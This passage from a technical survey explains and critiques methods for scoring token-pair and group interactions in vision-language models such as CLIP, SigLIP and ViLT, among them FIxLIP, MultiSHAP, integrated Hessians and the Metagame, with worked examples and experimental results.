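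With gradient-based scores, hiding each input in a pair can change the other's score by different amounts. For example, when the score is the gradient times the input, setting the second input of $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ to zero removes $x_1x_2^2$ from the first input's score, while setting the first to zero removes $2x_1x_2^2$ from the second's. Baniecki and colleagues applied Grad-ECLIP to MetaCLIP-2, a dual encoder, and recomputed the heatmap with different caption words hidden to see how word pairs such as "black" and "dog" change it. Pair scores computed this way inherit the flaws of the underlying method, and those based on gradients also require access to the model's internals.

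### FIxLIP: fitting all pairs at once

FIxLIP, which Baniecki and colleagues developed in 2025 for dual encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, estimates scores for all pairs from one collection of masked inputs. Averaging four runs per context for every pair separately would leave most of the information in each run unused.

FIxLIP starts with the masking game, where $v(M)$ is the similarity score with only the tokens in $M$ visible. It hides a patch by setting its pixels to zero after the usual normalization, which makes the patch an average colour rather than black. It hides a word with the text encoder's attention mask, so the other words can't attend to it. The caption's start and end markers always stay visible. Since the choice of mask could affect the score of an empty input, the researchers checked that score for captions of different lengths and found it roughly constant.

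The next step is a surrogate, a simple function that should imitate the game:

$$\hat v(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}.$$

The $e_{ij}$ are the interaction scores. FIxLIP chooses all coefficients together to minimize the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{M}p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\bigl(v(M)-\hat v(M)\bigr)^2.$$

The weight of a mask is the probability of getting it by leaving each token visible with probability $p$. There are too many masks ($2^n$) to evaluate them all, so FIxLIP draws masks with these probabilities and fits the surrogate to them by ordinary least squares.

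Applied to the three-token example with $p=0.7$, the exact fit gives a constant of 0.69, single scores of −0.98 for each word and 0.02 for the patch, and pair scores of 2.4 for the two words and 3.4 for each word with the patch. The pair scores are the weighted Banzhaf indices. The surrogate compares with the model as follows:

| Visible tokens | none | r | b | p | r, b | r, p | b, p | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
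| Model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Surrogate | 0.69 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 7.95 |

The surrogate can't be exact because it has no term for the triple. Its error is smallest for the complete input, which has a weight of 0.34, and largest for the empty input, which has a weight of 0.03. With $p=0.3$, the error would instead be largest for the complete input (7.31) and smallest for the empty one (0.05).

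The parameter $p$ helps to avoid unnatural inputs. A photograph with nine tenths of its patches blanked out and a caption reduced to "a" and "of" are unlike anything CLIP saw in training, so its similarity score for them may mean little. For an image and caption with 60 tokens in total, the Shapley interaction index puts about half of its weight on contexts with fewer than 30 visible tokens. With $p=0.7$, such contexts get about 0.1% of the weight.

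But $p$ also changes what the score means. As $p$ approaches 0, the score for "red" and the patch approaches 2, their joint effect when everything else is hidden. As $p$ approaches 1, the score approaches 4, their joint effect when everything else is visible. Raising $p$ to keep the inputs natural therefore also gives the effects of larger groups more weight in each pair's score. This arguably suits explaining a particular prediction, since the model made it with everything visible, but a lower $p$ is better for finding which effects belong to the pair alone.

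### Separate masks for image and text

FIxLIP is efficient because a dual encoder computes image and caption vectors separately. If the image is masked in 1,000 ways and the caption in 1,000 ways, encoding each version once takes 2,000 encoder runs. Comparing every image vector with every caption vector then yields 1,000,000 similarity scores.

These scores provide less information than a million independent ones, because one unusual masked image affects a thousand of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the surrogate's error remains unbiased, but that its variance is at least as large as with the same number of independent masks.

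The trick requires sampling the image and text masks independently, which is automatic when each token is kept or hidden independently of the others. Under the Shapley weights, the two masks are linked through the total number of visible tokens, and Baniecki and colleagues say it is unknown whether those weights can be split by modality. This is one of their two reasons for preferring the Banzhaf index. The trick also fails for models with joint self-attention, such as VisualBERT, because they must be run separately for each combination of masks, although the rest of FIxLIP would still work.

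### Why both kinds of pairs come out together

The surrogate has a coefficient for each pair regardless of modality, whether the pair is two words, two patches, or a word and a patch. All three kinds are estimated from the same masked inputs. A version of CLIP with 196 patches and a 30-token caption has 25,425 pairs: 435 between words, 19,110 between patches and 5,880 across modalities.

That is a lot of coefficients to fit, so FIxLIP offers two shortcuts for larger models. One scores each token on its own, keeps the 72 or so with the largest scores, and fits only the 2,556 pairs among them. This could discard a token with strong interactions if it raises the similarity in some contexts and lowers it in others, because its average effect is then near zero.

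The other shortcut fits pair terms only for cross-modal pairs. In the three-token example, this leaves both cross-modal scores at 3.4, because independent masks keep one pair term from absorbing the effect of another. The fit instead moves the joint effect of the two words into the single scores, so the score for "red" changes from −0.98 to 0.70. With enough samples, the shortcut therefore preserves the word-patch scores but changes what the single scores mean.

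Pair scores can reveal errors that a heatmap of single-token scores would not show. For a caption about a doll suspended between two parking meters, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and an image patch showing the printed word "dollar". CLIP matched the caption with the right photograph, but partly for the wrong reason. A heatmap might have marked both the word and the patch as important without connecting them.

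Thies and colleagues keep the same game but replace the regression with ProxySHAP, which fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled masks and then computes the trees' interaction indices exactly. Two tokens that never appear on the same path through a tree get a score of zero from that tree, so the method doesn't have to estimate thousands of coefficients. An optional correction accounts for the difference between the trees and the model. In a test with 200 images and captions, the trees explained CLIP better than FIxLIP's regression did with the same number of model calls, and the correction didn't improve the explanations further. CLIP's true interactions are unknown, so this comparison relies on indirect measures of quality.

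### MultiSHAP: a matrix of patches and words

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) scores only cross-modal pairs, each made up of an image patch and a word. It produces a matrix with one row per patch and one column per word, where each entry is meant to be the Shapley interaction index of that pair. The column for a word can be drawn over the image as a heatmap, with red for positive interactions and blue for negative ones.

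The estimator samples 128 contexts. It replaces hidden patches with zeros and hidden words with a mask token. In each context, it computes the pair difference for every patch and word that are both hidden. Each pair's entry in the matrix is the average of its differences.

It isn't quite clear which index this estimates. The formula for the index has an extra factor of ½ that the estimator omits. The text describes sampling evenly across context sizes, which would fit the Shapley index, but the printed algorithm draws each context uniformly from all sets of tokens, which gives the Banzhaf index with $p=0.5$. The two indices agree in the three-token example but can differ when there are more tokens. Under the printed algorithm, both members of a pair are missing from only about a quarter of the contexts, so each entry is estimated from about 32 samples.

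Wang and Wang tested four combinations of model and data. ViLT, a transformer with joint self-attention, answered questions from VQAv2. GestaltMML, a medical model, identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces in the GestaltMatcher Database. CLIP matched captions with photographs from MSCOCO and from Flickr30K. Each model receives the image as 49 patches. The researchers sampled 500 examples per dataset and repeated this with three random seeds.

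To summarize a matrix, they divide the sum of its positive entries by the sum of the absolute values of all entries. This synergy ratio is above 0.5 when positive interactions outweigh negative ones. They then sort examples by whether the ratio is high or low and whether the model was right, and describe four patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful synergy | Correct diagnosis of Cornelia de Lange syndrome, with positive interactions around the eyes and upper lip | 0.54 |
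| Harmful synergy | "What color is the top of the bottle in the fridge?", answered "orange" instead of "white", with positive interactions on other colourful objects | 0.62 |
| Helpful suppression | "Are both dogs white?", correctly answered "no", with negative interactions on the white dog | 0.41 |
| Harmful suppression | A patient with Cornelia de Lange syndrome diagnosed with Robinow syndrome, with negative interactions around the eyes and mouth | 0.46 |

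The caption experiments are easier to interpret because the two matrices belong to the same picture, so the difference must come from the caption. For a photograph of a baby with a banana, the correct caption had a ratio of 0.57, with positive interactions concentrated on the banana. A false caption about a watermelon had a ratio of 0.47, with negative interactions in the same place. A photograph of onions gave a similar result.

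The four patterns are weaker evidence. Each rests on a few chosen examples, and Wang and Wang don't report how often each occurs. The labels "helpful" and "harmful" only restate whether the answer was right. A negative interaction doesn't necessarily mean that the model filtered out misleading evidence, since two redundant tokens also have one. The white dog's negative scores may be suppression, as Wang and Wang say, but we can't tell without knowing the separate effects of the word and the patches.

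Wang and Wang describe the score they explain as the logit of the *predicted* answer, but define it using the *correct* one. These differ when the model answers wrongly, and in the bottle example the difference reverses the explanation. Positive interactions on colourful objects helped to cause the error if the score was the logit of "orange", but worked against it if the score was the logit of "white".

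Averaged over each dataset, the synergy ratio was 0.515 for VQAv2, 0.517 for the medical data, 0.558 for MSCOCO and 0.537 for Flickr30K. Wang and Wang attribute these differences to the tasks, suggesting for instance that the literal captions of MSCOCO encourage synergy. But sampling noise alone would give a ratio near 0.5, because it would produce about as much positive as negative error. With so few contexts per entry, 0.515 is hard to interpret without knowing the ratio for a model that has no interactions.

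Among three genetic syndromes, the mean ratio was highest for Cornelia de Lange syndrome (0.613), which has very distinctive facial features, followed by Noonan syndrome (0.591) and Angelman syndrome (0.543), which is the hardest of the three to recognize from a face. This order fits the idea that the model combines image and text more when the face is informative, but it is based on only three syndromes.

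### Two earlier approximations

DIME (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) separates the contributions of single modalities from their interaction. It estimates what the image and the text would each contribute on their own by averaging the model's output over other texts and other images, and treats the rest of the output as the interaction. It then runs LIME on each part.

If we hide tokens instead of taking averages in the three-token example, the words alone contribute 1 and the patch alone contributes 1, so the multimodal part is 6. When the patch is visible, that part is 2 with either word alone and 6 with both. LIME would give both words and the patch positive scores for it. These scores show which tokens take part in the cross-modal effect, but not which word goes with which patch. The pairing is obvious here because there is only one patch, but it wouldn't be with 196.

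InteractionLIME, by Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), is designed to score pairs. It approximates the model near a given example with a bilinear function, which multiplies a variable for a part of one modality's input by a variable for a part of the other's, so each product corresponds to one cross-modal pair.

A purely bilinear function has no terms for single tokens or for pairs of words, so their effects are either left unexplained or wrongly included in the word-patch scores. When fitted to the three-token example with equal weight on all eight masks, it gives each word a score of 11/3 with the patch, while the Shapley and Banzhaf indices at equal weights give 3. The extra 2/3 comes from the patch's individual effect and the two words' joint effect. FIxLIP's surrogate can be seen as a bilinear function with the missing terms added.

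### Models that generate text

CLIP has a similarity score and ViLT has a logit for each answer, but a model that writes a sentence has no single output number. The usual solution is to take the response the model gave to the complete input and measure how probable that same response remains when tokens are hidden. Yuan and colleagues use the response's log-probability when they hide the whole image or the whole prompt, and it could also be used when hiding a single word and a single patch.

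However, fixing the response can make parts of the image look less important than they were, because the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens as well as the image. After "a dog playing with a basket", the next token is probably "ball" whatever the picture shows, so hiding the ball in the picture can have little effect on the prediction.

*SPEX* (2025) applied masking to LLaVA-NeXT with a photograph of a dog and a basketball. Asked what the image showed, the model answered "A dog playing with a basketball." The dog patches and the ball patches had positive interactions, so showing both raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions, which suggests redundancy. SPEX takes the positive interactions as evidence that the model understood the dog and the ball as playing together. This conclusion is somewhat too strong.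 The response names both objects, so a model could produce the same scores merely by giving a sentence with "dog" and "basketball" a higher probability when both are visible.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) extends pair scores to policies that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It groups the inputs into blocks, each holding one modality during one phase of a task, and measures the pair difference between an earlier and a later block. It then averages this difference over contexts, with all context sizes evenly represented. The paper states that this average isn't an approximation of the Shapley interaction index, but its expected value equals the index if the contexts of each size are also drawn uniformly.

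Blocks make the number of pairs manageable. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) instead preselects features with a composite method, attention rollout weighted by gradients. It then estimates the Shapley interaction index only for cross-modal pairs of the selected features. The method therefore depends on the model's internals, and it never scores a pair that the composite map misses.

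The same paper adds a separate redundancy score, which is high when at least one of two features is strong evidence alone and the two together provide about as much evidence as the stronger one. This score distinguishes redundancy from suppression, which a negative interaction alone can't do. In suppression, one token cancels the other, so their joint effect is far below that of the stronger token and the redundancy score stays low.

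### Are model-agnostic methods limited to single modalities?

Methods that hide parts of the input can capture interactions across modalities. FIxLIP does this, contrary to the claim by Kibria and colleagues that model-agnostic methods tend to capture only interactions within a modality. MultiSHAP outputs only cross-modal pairs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) also hides image patches and words together when it explains CLIP.

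A masking method can find interactions only among the parts of the input that the researcher hides. In the basketball example, the study masked only image patches, so the interactions it reported are between regions of the image. Sampling more patch masks would not have shown how the word "shown" or "image" in the question affected those regions. If the study had also masked words in the question, the same pair difference would have covered both modalities.

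These methods are also not fully "model-agnostic", because they need more than a model's text output. FIxLIP needs control over the attention mask to hide words, and its separate sampling needs the two encoders' vectors. MultiSHAP needs a numerical score for a chosen answer. A commercial chatbot that returns only text provides none of these, so a user would have to delete words from the prompt, paint over parts of the picture and estimate the probability of an answer by asking many times.

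## How can gradients score each pair of tokens?

Gradient methods use second derivatives, instead of hiding tokens, to measure interactions. They need full access to the model but don't have to sample hundreds of masked contexts.

A mixed second derivative is the rate at which the gradient for one input number changes as another input number changes. For $f=x_1+x_2$, the gradient for $x_1$ is always 1, so the mixed derivative is 0. For $f=x_1x_2$, the gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2$, so the mixed derivative is 1.

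For two inputs, adding up the mixed derivative over all combinations of values between the baseline and the actual input gives exactly the pair interaction from masking:

$$\iint\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2=v(1,2)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\text{none}).$$

The derivative at a single point can be far from this total. For $x_1x_2^2$ with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the interaction is 1, but the mixed derivative is 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

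A token is a vector, so two tokens with 512 numbers each have 512 × 512 = 262,144 mixed derivatives between them. The pair's score is the sum of these derivatives, each weighted by how far its two numbers are from their baselines.

### Integrated Hessians

The matrix of all second derivatives of a function is called its Hessian. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced integrated Hessians, which accumulate these derivatives along a path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The idea is to apply integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives input $i$ the score

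$$\phi_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

This score is itself a function of all the inputs, so a second pass can measure how much input $j$ contributed to it. For two different inputs, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,H_{ij}\bigl(x'+st\,(x-x')\bigr)\,ds\,dt,$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the Hessian's entry for inputs $i$ and $j$, and $s$ and $t$ run along the path in the first and second pass. The diagonal entries $\Gamma_{ii}$ also contain a term with ordinary gradients. All entries together add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ equals $\Gamma_{ji}$ if the second derivatives are continuous. In practice a sum over sample points replaces the integrals. About 50 points are often enough and fewer than 300 always were in the experiments by Janizek and colleagues.

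The path matters when a model's output levels off. Janizek and colleagues trained a network whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The output is flat near each of the four possible inputs, so the Hessian there is zero and shows no interaction. Integrated gradients gives both inputs a score of 0 whether both are off or both are on. Integrated Hessians gives only zeros when both are off, but a pair score of −5.48 when both are on.

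Networks with the activation function ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, need one more step. They consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, and the second derivative is zero on every piece. For example, the feature $\max(0,x_r+x_p-1)$ from the discussion of circuits is active only when "red" and the ball patch are both visible. Its interaction is 1, all of which comes from the kink. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with the smooth function $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$ when they compute the explanation, without retraining the model. A larger $\beta$ follows ReLU more closely but requires more sample points. Many transformers use smooth activation functions such as GELU, so they don't need this replacement.

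On text, the scores can explain why two models disagree. Given "this movie was not bad", a fine-tuned DistilBERT was 98.2% confident that the review was positive, and a simpler convolutional network was 97.6% confident that it was negative. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

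Janizek and colleagues also ran a test with known interactions, using simulated data with ten inputs and 20 interacting pairs. They removed the interactions in the order each method ranked them and retrained the network each time. Integrated Hessians found the largest interactions as quickly as the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index, and more quickly than four other methods. The one check on real data used a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. It showed a strongly negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which agreed with external measurements. None of the tests used a multimodal transformer.

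### From the whole image and caption to single pairs

Dual encoders allow a simpler calculation that needs no second derivatives. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, write the similarity between an image $a$ and a caption $b$ as

$$f(a,b)=\sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b),$$

where $g_k$ and $h_k$ are the $k$-th entries of the image vector and the caption vector. The baselines are a black image $r_a$ and a sequence of padding tokens $r_b$. The derivation starts from

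$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b),$$

which is the pair formula with the whole image as one unit and the whole caption as the other. In the three-token example its value was 6. The remaining steps divide this total among the individual pairs:

1. Rewrite the total as a double integral of mixed derivatives, as for two single inputs above, with $x$ for the image as it changes from $r_a$ to $a$ and $y$ for the caption as it changes from $r_b$ to $b$. The number $x_i$ is one entry of the image's representation and $y_j$ is one entry of the caption's.
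2. Separate the integrals. The image vector does not depend on the caption, nor the caption vector on the image, so the double integral becomes a product of two single ones:

$$\sum_k\int\frac{\partial g_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i\;\int\frac{\partial h_k(y)}{\partial y_j}\,dy_j.$$

3. Follow a straight line from each baseline to the input. A Jacobian is the matrix of gradients for every entry of an output vector, and its average along the line is the integrated Jacobian:

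$$J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\bigl(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The caption's integrated Jacobian $J^b_{kj}$ has the same form.

4. Multiply everything together to score each pair of entries:

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Bigl(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Bigr)(b-r_b)_j.$$

5. Add up $A_{ij}$ over all the entries that belong to one patch and all the entries that belong to one word. This leaves a single score for each word and patch.

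Put differently, the method gives each patch a share of the change in the image vector and each word a share of the change in the caption vector. The score for a word and a patch is the dot product of their shares. Here is an invented example with vectors of only two entries:

| | "red" (1, −1) | "ball" (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball patch (2, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Grass patch (0, 1) | −1 | 1 |

The four scores add up to 6. The complete vectors give the same total, because the patches sum to (2, 2), the words sum to (3, 0), and the dot product of these sums is 6.

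### What is exact and what is approximate

The scores add up to the four-term expression, apart from the error from approximating the integrals with sums. This error shrinks as the number of steps grows, and Moeller and colleagues use 50 steps.

They also treat the sum as an approximation of the similarity $f(a,b)$. This requires the three terms with baselines to be close to zero, which is doubtful for a model that scales its vectors to length 1. In such a model, even a black image has a vector of length 1, which may be somewhat similar to any caption. If the three terms aren't close to zero, the scores still add up to the interaction between image and caption, but not to $f(a,b)$.

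How the total is divided among pairs depends on the straight path, and the pair scores include effects of larger groups. If a dual encoder has the values from the three-token example and treats "red" and "ball" alike, each word's score with the patch is 3, which is the pair's own coefficient of 2 plus half of the coefficient for all three tokens.

Treating each position's score as the score of a single image patch is also an approximation. In their experiments, Moeller and colleagues applied the method to the second-to-last hidden layer of each encoder, because going back to the original inputs takes far more compute. By that layer, attention has already mixed information between positions, so a high score for the ball's position may partly come from the lawn around it.

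The separation in step 2 fails once the encoders exchange information. If cross-attention lets the image vector depend on the caption, the gradient of $g_k$ changes with $y$, and the double integral no longer splits into a product. The first step remains correct for any differentiable model, but computing it requires second derivatives at each combination of a partly revealed image and a partly revealed caption. With 50 steps for each, there are 2,500 combinations instead of 50 points in each encoder.

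### Comparing two captions or two images

Moeller and colleagues can also score pairs of words or pairs of patches, but each pair takes one token from each of two separate inputs. They run the same encoder on both inputs. For the captions "A hot dog sitting on a table covered in confetti" and "Surrounded by glitter, there is a sausage in a bun", the scores show which words in one caption the model matches with which words in the other. The same method scores pairs of patches from two photographs.

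The method doesn't measure intra-modal interactions as defined earlier, such as the joint effect of "hot" and "dog" *within* one caption on its similarity to an image. Measuring that effect requires mixed derivatives inside the text encoder, which the derivation never computes, so the method can't show whether CLIP combined the two words or treated them separately. Integrated Hessians over all tokens would cover both these pairs and cross-modal ones.

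### Does CLIP match words with the right objects?

Moeller and colleagues tested the scores on pictures in which people had drawn boxes around objects. They used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, 8,000 from Flickr30k and 500 from HNC, a dataset with captions built from templates. For each patch, they added up its scores with the words that name an object, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the object's box.

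The table gives the percentage of correct patches for OpenAI's CLIP with patches of 16 by 16 pixels:

| Method | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the final patch and word vectors | 21.4 | 23.3 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 33.1 |
| Multiplying patch and word vectors from a hidden layer | 38.1 | 37.4 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 79.0 | 72.1 |

Interaction-CAM is the same calculation with a single step and baselines of zero, so its lower result shows how much the path adds. The comparison with InteractionLIME is less informative. Moeller and colleagues had to reimplement it because its code wasn't available, and they fitted it to 1,000 masked inputs. With about 200 patches and 10 words, it had to estimate about 2,000 coefficients, twice the number of inputs. They suspect it did well when they removed words but poorly when they removed patches because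 there were so many patches.

The other CLIP models performed worse than OpenAI's. Moeller and colleagues then fine-tuned all of them for five epochs on COCO's training captions. Every model improved, but only the one trained on LAION caught up with OpenAI's. The fine-tuning used the usual matching of images with captions, without any boxes.

| Model or training data | COCO, before fine-tuning | COCO, after fine-tuning |
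|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.0 | 82.9 |
| LAION | 63.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonPool | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| DataComp | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| DFN | 54.3 | 74.6 |
| MetaCLIP | 52.3 | 77.1 |

Moeller and colleagues conclude that the models are much worse at linking words with objects outside the domain of their training data. That conclusion is plausible, but the percentages measure the model and the explanation method together. A wrong patch can mean either that CLIP used the wrong part of the picture or that the method credited the wrong part.

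The differences between objects were even larger. For the model trained on LAION, before fine-tuning, the share of positive scores inside the box averaged 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. Mobile phones and baseball bats also did badly. Part of this gap probably comes from size, since half the total would fall inside a box that covers half the picture even if the scores were random. But box size can't explain why fine-tuning improved most classes, especially horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks, because the boxes stayed the same.

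CLIP also seems to penalize mismatches between a caption and an image. In COCO pictures with two different objects, the score between an object's name and its own box was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the score between the name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6%. In another test, Moeller and colleagues replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. The score with the original object's box fell in 95.2% of 100 hand-written COCO examples and in 74.1% of the HNC examples.

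They also examined the worst cases by hand, around 200 for each of three models, and found five kinds of failure:

- scenes in which objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields
- scores that spill over the edge of the box
- objects that are covered or only partly visible
- objects that the model confused with something else
- difficult or unusual scenes.

About half of the failures were of the first kind. A model that links "bat" with the whole baseball field may still match most captions correctly, because the training data rarely forces it to tell the two apart.

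### How integrated Hessians leak

For models in which the modalities mix, integrated Hessians remain an option, but they assign part of each interaction to single inputs. Baniecki and colleagues demonstrate this in their paper on meta-attributions with a function used earlier,

$$f=x_1+x_1x_2^2$$

and a baseline of zero. Take $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, so the output is 10. The first input alone contributes 1, the second alone contributes 0, and the remaining 9 is their interaction.

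Integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 4 and 6. The second score comes entirely from the product term, so it should count as a joint effect. But the second pass of integrated Hessians divides the 6 between the inputs by increasing both together from zero, assigning 2 to the first and 4 to the second. The 4 goes on the diagonal, where it looks like an individual effect of the second input, even though that input has no effect on its own. Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal entry as the main effect that remains after subtracting all interactions, which is incorrect here.

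The share that leaks also depends on the shape of the function. The off-diagonal entries contain half of the interaction for $x_1x_2$, 4/9 for $x_1x_2^2$, and only about 0.35 for the ReLU feature with "red" and the patch, even with a very close smooth approximation. A weaker interaction can therefore get a higher score than a stronger one. The simulated test was unlikely to reveal this because all pairs in one run used the same type of function.

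The method for dual encoders avoids the problem for pairs of tokens from different modalities. It moves the image and the caption along separate paths, so the calculation covers every combination of positions on the two paths. If $x_1$ belongs to the image and $x_2$ to the caption, their score is the full 9.

### The Metagame

The Metagame is the method from the previous section that measures how hiding one token changes another token's score. It also solves the leakage problem, for any first-order method that can run on masked inputs. For a target token $i$, the value of the game is the score that $i$ receives when only $i$ and the tokens in $S$ are visible:

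$$\nu_i(S)=\phi_i(S\cup\{i\}).$$

The influence of token $j$ on the score of token $i$ is the Shapley value of $j$ in this game,

$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all sets $S$ without $i$ and $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The individual effect of $i$ is its score when everything else is hidden. This effect and the influences of all the other tokens add up exactly to the original score $\phi_i$.

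Token $i$ stays visible throughout, so its own contribution can't mix with those of other tokens. In the example, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of 6 when $x_1$ is visible and 0 when $x_1$ is hidden. The individual effect of $x_2$ is therefore 0, and the influence of $x_1$ on $x_2$ is 6.

| Method | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Influence of $x_2$ on $x_1$ | Influence of $x_1$ on $x_2$ | Total |
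|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Metagame with integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Metagame with Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Metagame with gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

The total for gradient times input is 28 because its scores don't add up to the model's output, and the Metagame reproduces the scores it decomposes, including their errors. For integrated gradients, adding the scores for the two directions gives a symmetric index called Sum of Powers, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proposed in 2023.

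### Experiments with the Metagame

Baniecki and colleagues applied the Metagame to three kinds of model. For language models, they used eight versions of Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and AttnLRP as the first-order method. One prompt asked whether a recipe with honey butter was suitable for a vegan guest. AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the Metagame added links between tokens, such as "honey" and "butter". For 21 prompts, people had labelled which pairs of tokens interact. The Metagame ranked those pairs higher than did a baseline that adds the two tokens' scores.

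This is weak evidence. The baseline lets two scores of opposite sign cancel, which puts it at a disadvantage on exactly the pairs where one token modifies another. The labels also reflect what people expect to interact rather than what the model combined. Baniecki and colleagues themselves describe the experiment as a qualitative showcase.

The larger experiments, on vision-language encoders, used grids of four ImageNet photographs and text that named up to four of the objects. Hiding words in the text and recomputing the image heatmap each time gives a score for each word's influence on each patch. The table shows the share of these scores that linked a word with the correct photograph when the text named all four objects. Random scores would give a share of 0.25.

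| Method | CLIP | MetaCLIP-2 | SigLIP-2, large | SigLIP-2, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metagame with the 2021 attention rules | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Metagame with Grad-ECLIP | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Metagame with MaskCLIP | 0.89 | – | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

MaskCLIP compares the features of each patch with the text. Without the Metagame, the three heatmap methods scored between 0.25 and 0.31, as expected from a single heatmap for the whole text. Choosing between removing words, masking them in the attention layers and replacing them changed the results by at most 0.05.

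The SigLIP-2 results also show that it is risky to judge a model's grounding by one method. SigLIP-2 often seems to link words with the wrong objects when judged by the integrated Jacobians, but the Metagame scores suggest that it usually links them with the right ones. Unlike CLIP, SigLIP-2 builds its image vector with an extra attention step that pools all the patches, and the integrated Jacobians may fail at this step.

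The third application was to FLUX.1 [schnell], which generates images from text. The existing method ConceptAttention draws a heatmap over the generated image for each concept, such as "cat" or "couch". The concepts compete in a softmax, so adding one changes the heatmaps of the others. Baniecki and colleagues averaged each heatmap over all subsets of the other concepts. On pictures with several objects, this raised the share of correctly labelled object pixels from 61.2% to 80.3% on Pascal VOC and from 57.2% to 70.6% on COCO. These percentages measure the accuracy of the heatmaps for individual concepts. The paper gives only examples of one concept's influence on another.

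### Does the direction belong to the model?

A directed score suggests that one token acts on another, as "not" acts on "bad". But the model's outputs alone don't determine a direction. The pair formula gives the same result when the two tokens swap places, and so does a mixed derivative if it is continuous. In the table, the same function, $x_1+x_1x_2^2$, has influences of 3 and 6, 4.5 and 4.5, or 9 and 18. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that the division depends on the underlying attribution method.

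With integrated gradients, the direction does reflect something about the function, because the squared variable $x_2$ gets the larger score. But if a token can only be visible (1) or hidden (0), then $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1x_2$ give identical outputs for every input. Integrated gradients still splits the first into 1/3 and 2/3 and the second into halves. The difference comes entirely from inputs in which a token is partly visible, which a model never receives.

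The same doubt applies to the small transformer that adds integers, mentioned earlier with AttnLRP. In one problem it must subtract −5, where "−5" is a single token. The Metagame with AttnLRP gives the minus sign an influence of +5.38 on "−5", and "−5" an influence of −1.95 on the minus sign. With Shapley values, the two influences are equal for any model, so this difference alone doesn't show that the minus sign changes the meaning of the number, as it does in arithmetic. That conclusion needs other evidence, such as an intervention on the path from one token to the other.

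In the experiment with FLUX.1, the direction is even less informative about the model. To save time, Baniecki and colleagues ran the model once and recomputed only the final softmax for each subset of concepts. Adding a concept to a softmax can only lower the shares of the others, so one concept's influence on another is always negative, regardless of how the image generator handles the two words.

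## How can interactions among groups of tokens be found?

Some answers depend on more than two tokens at once. To answer "Are the ball and the bucket on the same side of the picture?", a model needs the ball's patch, the bucket's patch and the word "same". If any of the three is missing, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A table of pair scores has no entry for such an effect, so researchers either group tokens in advance, build groups out of pairs or search for larger sets directly.

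### A joint effect without any pairs

We can give each of the three tokens a value of +1 or −1. The value of the ball patch is +1 if the ball is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and the bucket patch follows the same rule. The value of the word is +1 for "same" and −1 for "opposite". The function $f=x_1x_2x_3$ is +1 when the correct answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". This is a three-way parity function, so changing any one value reverses the answer.

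Suppose both objects are on the left and the question says "same", so all three values are +1. Hiding a token can mean setting it to 0, which favours neither value, or setting it to −1, as if the object were on the other side or the word were "opposite":

| Number of visible tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ with hidden tokens at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $f$ with hidden tokens at −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

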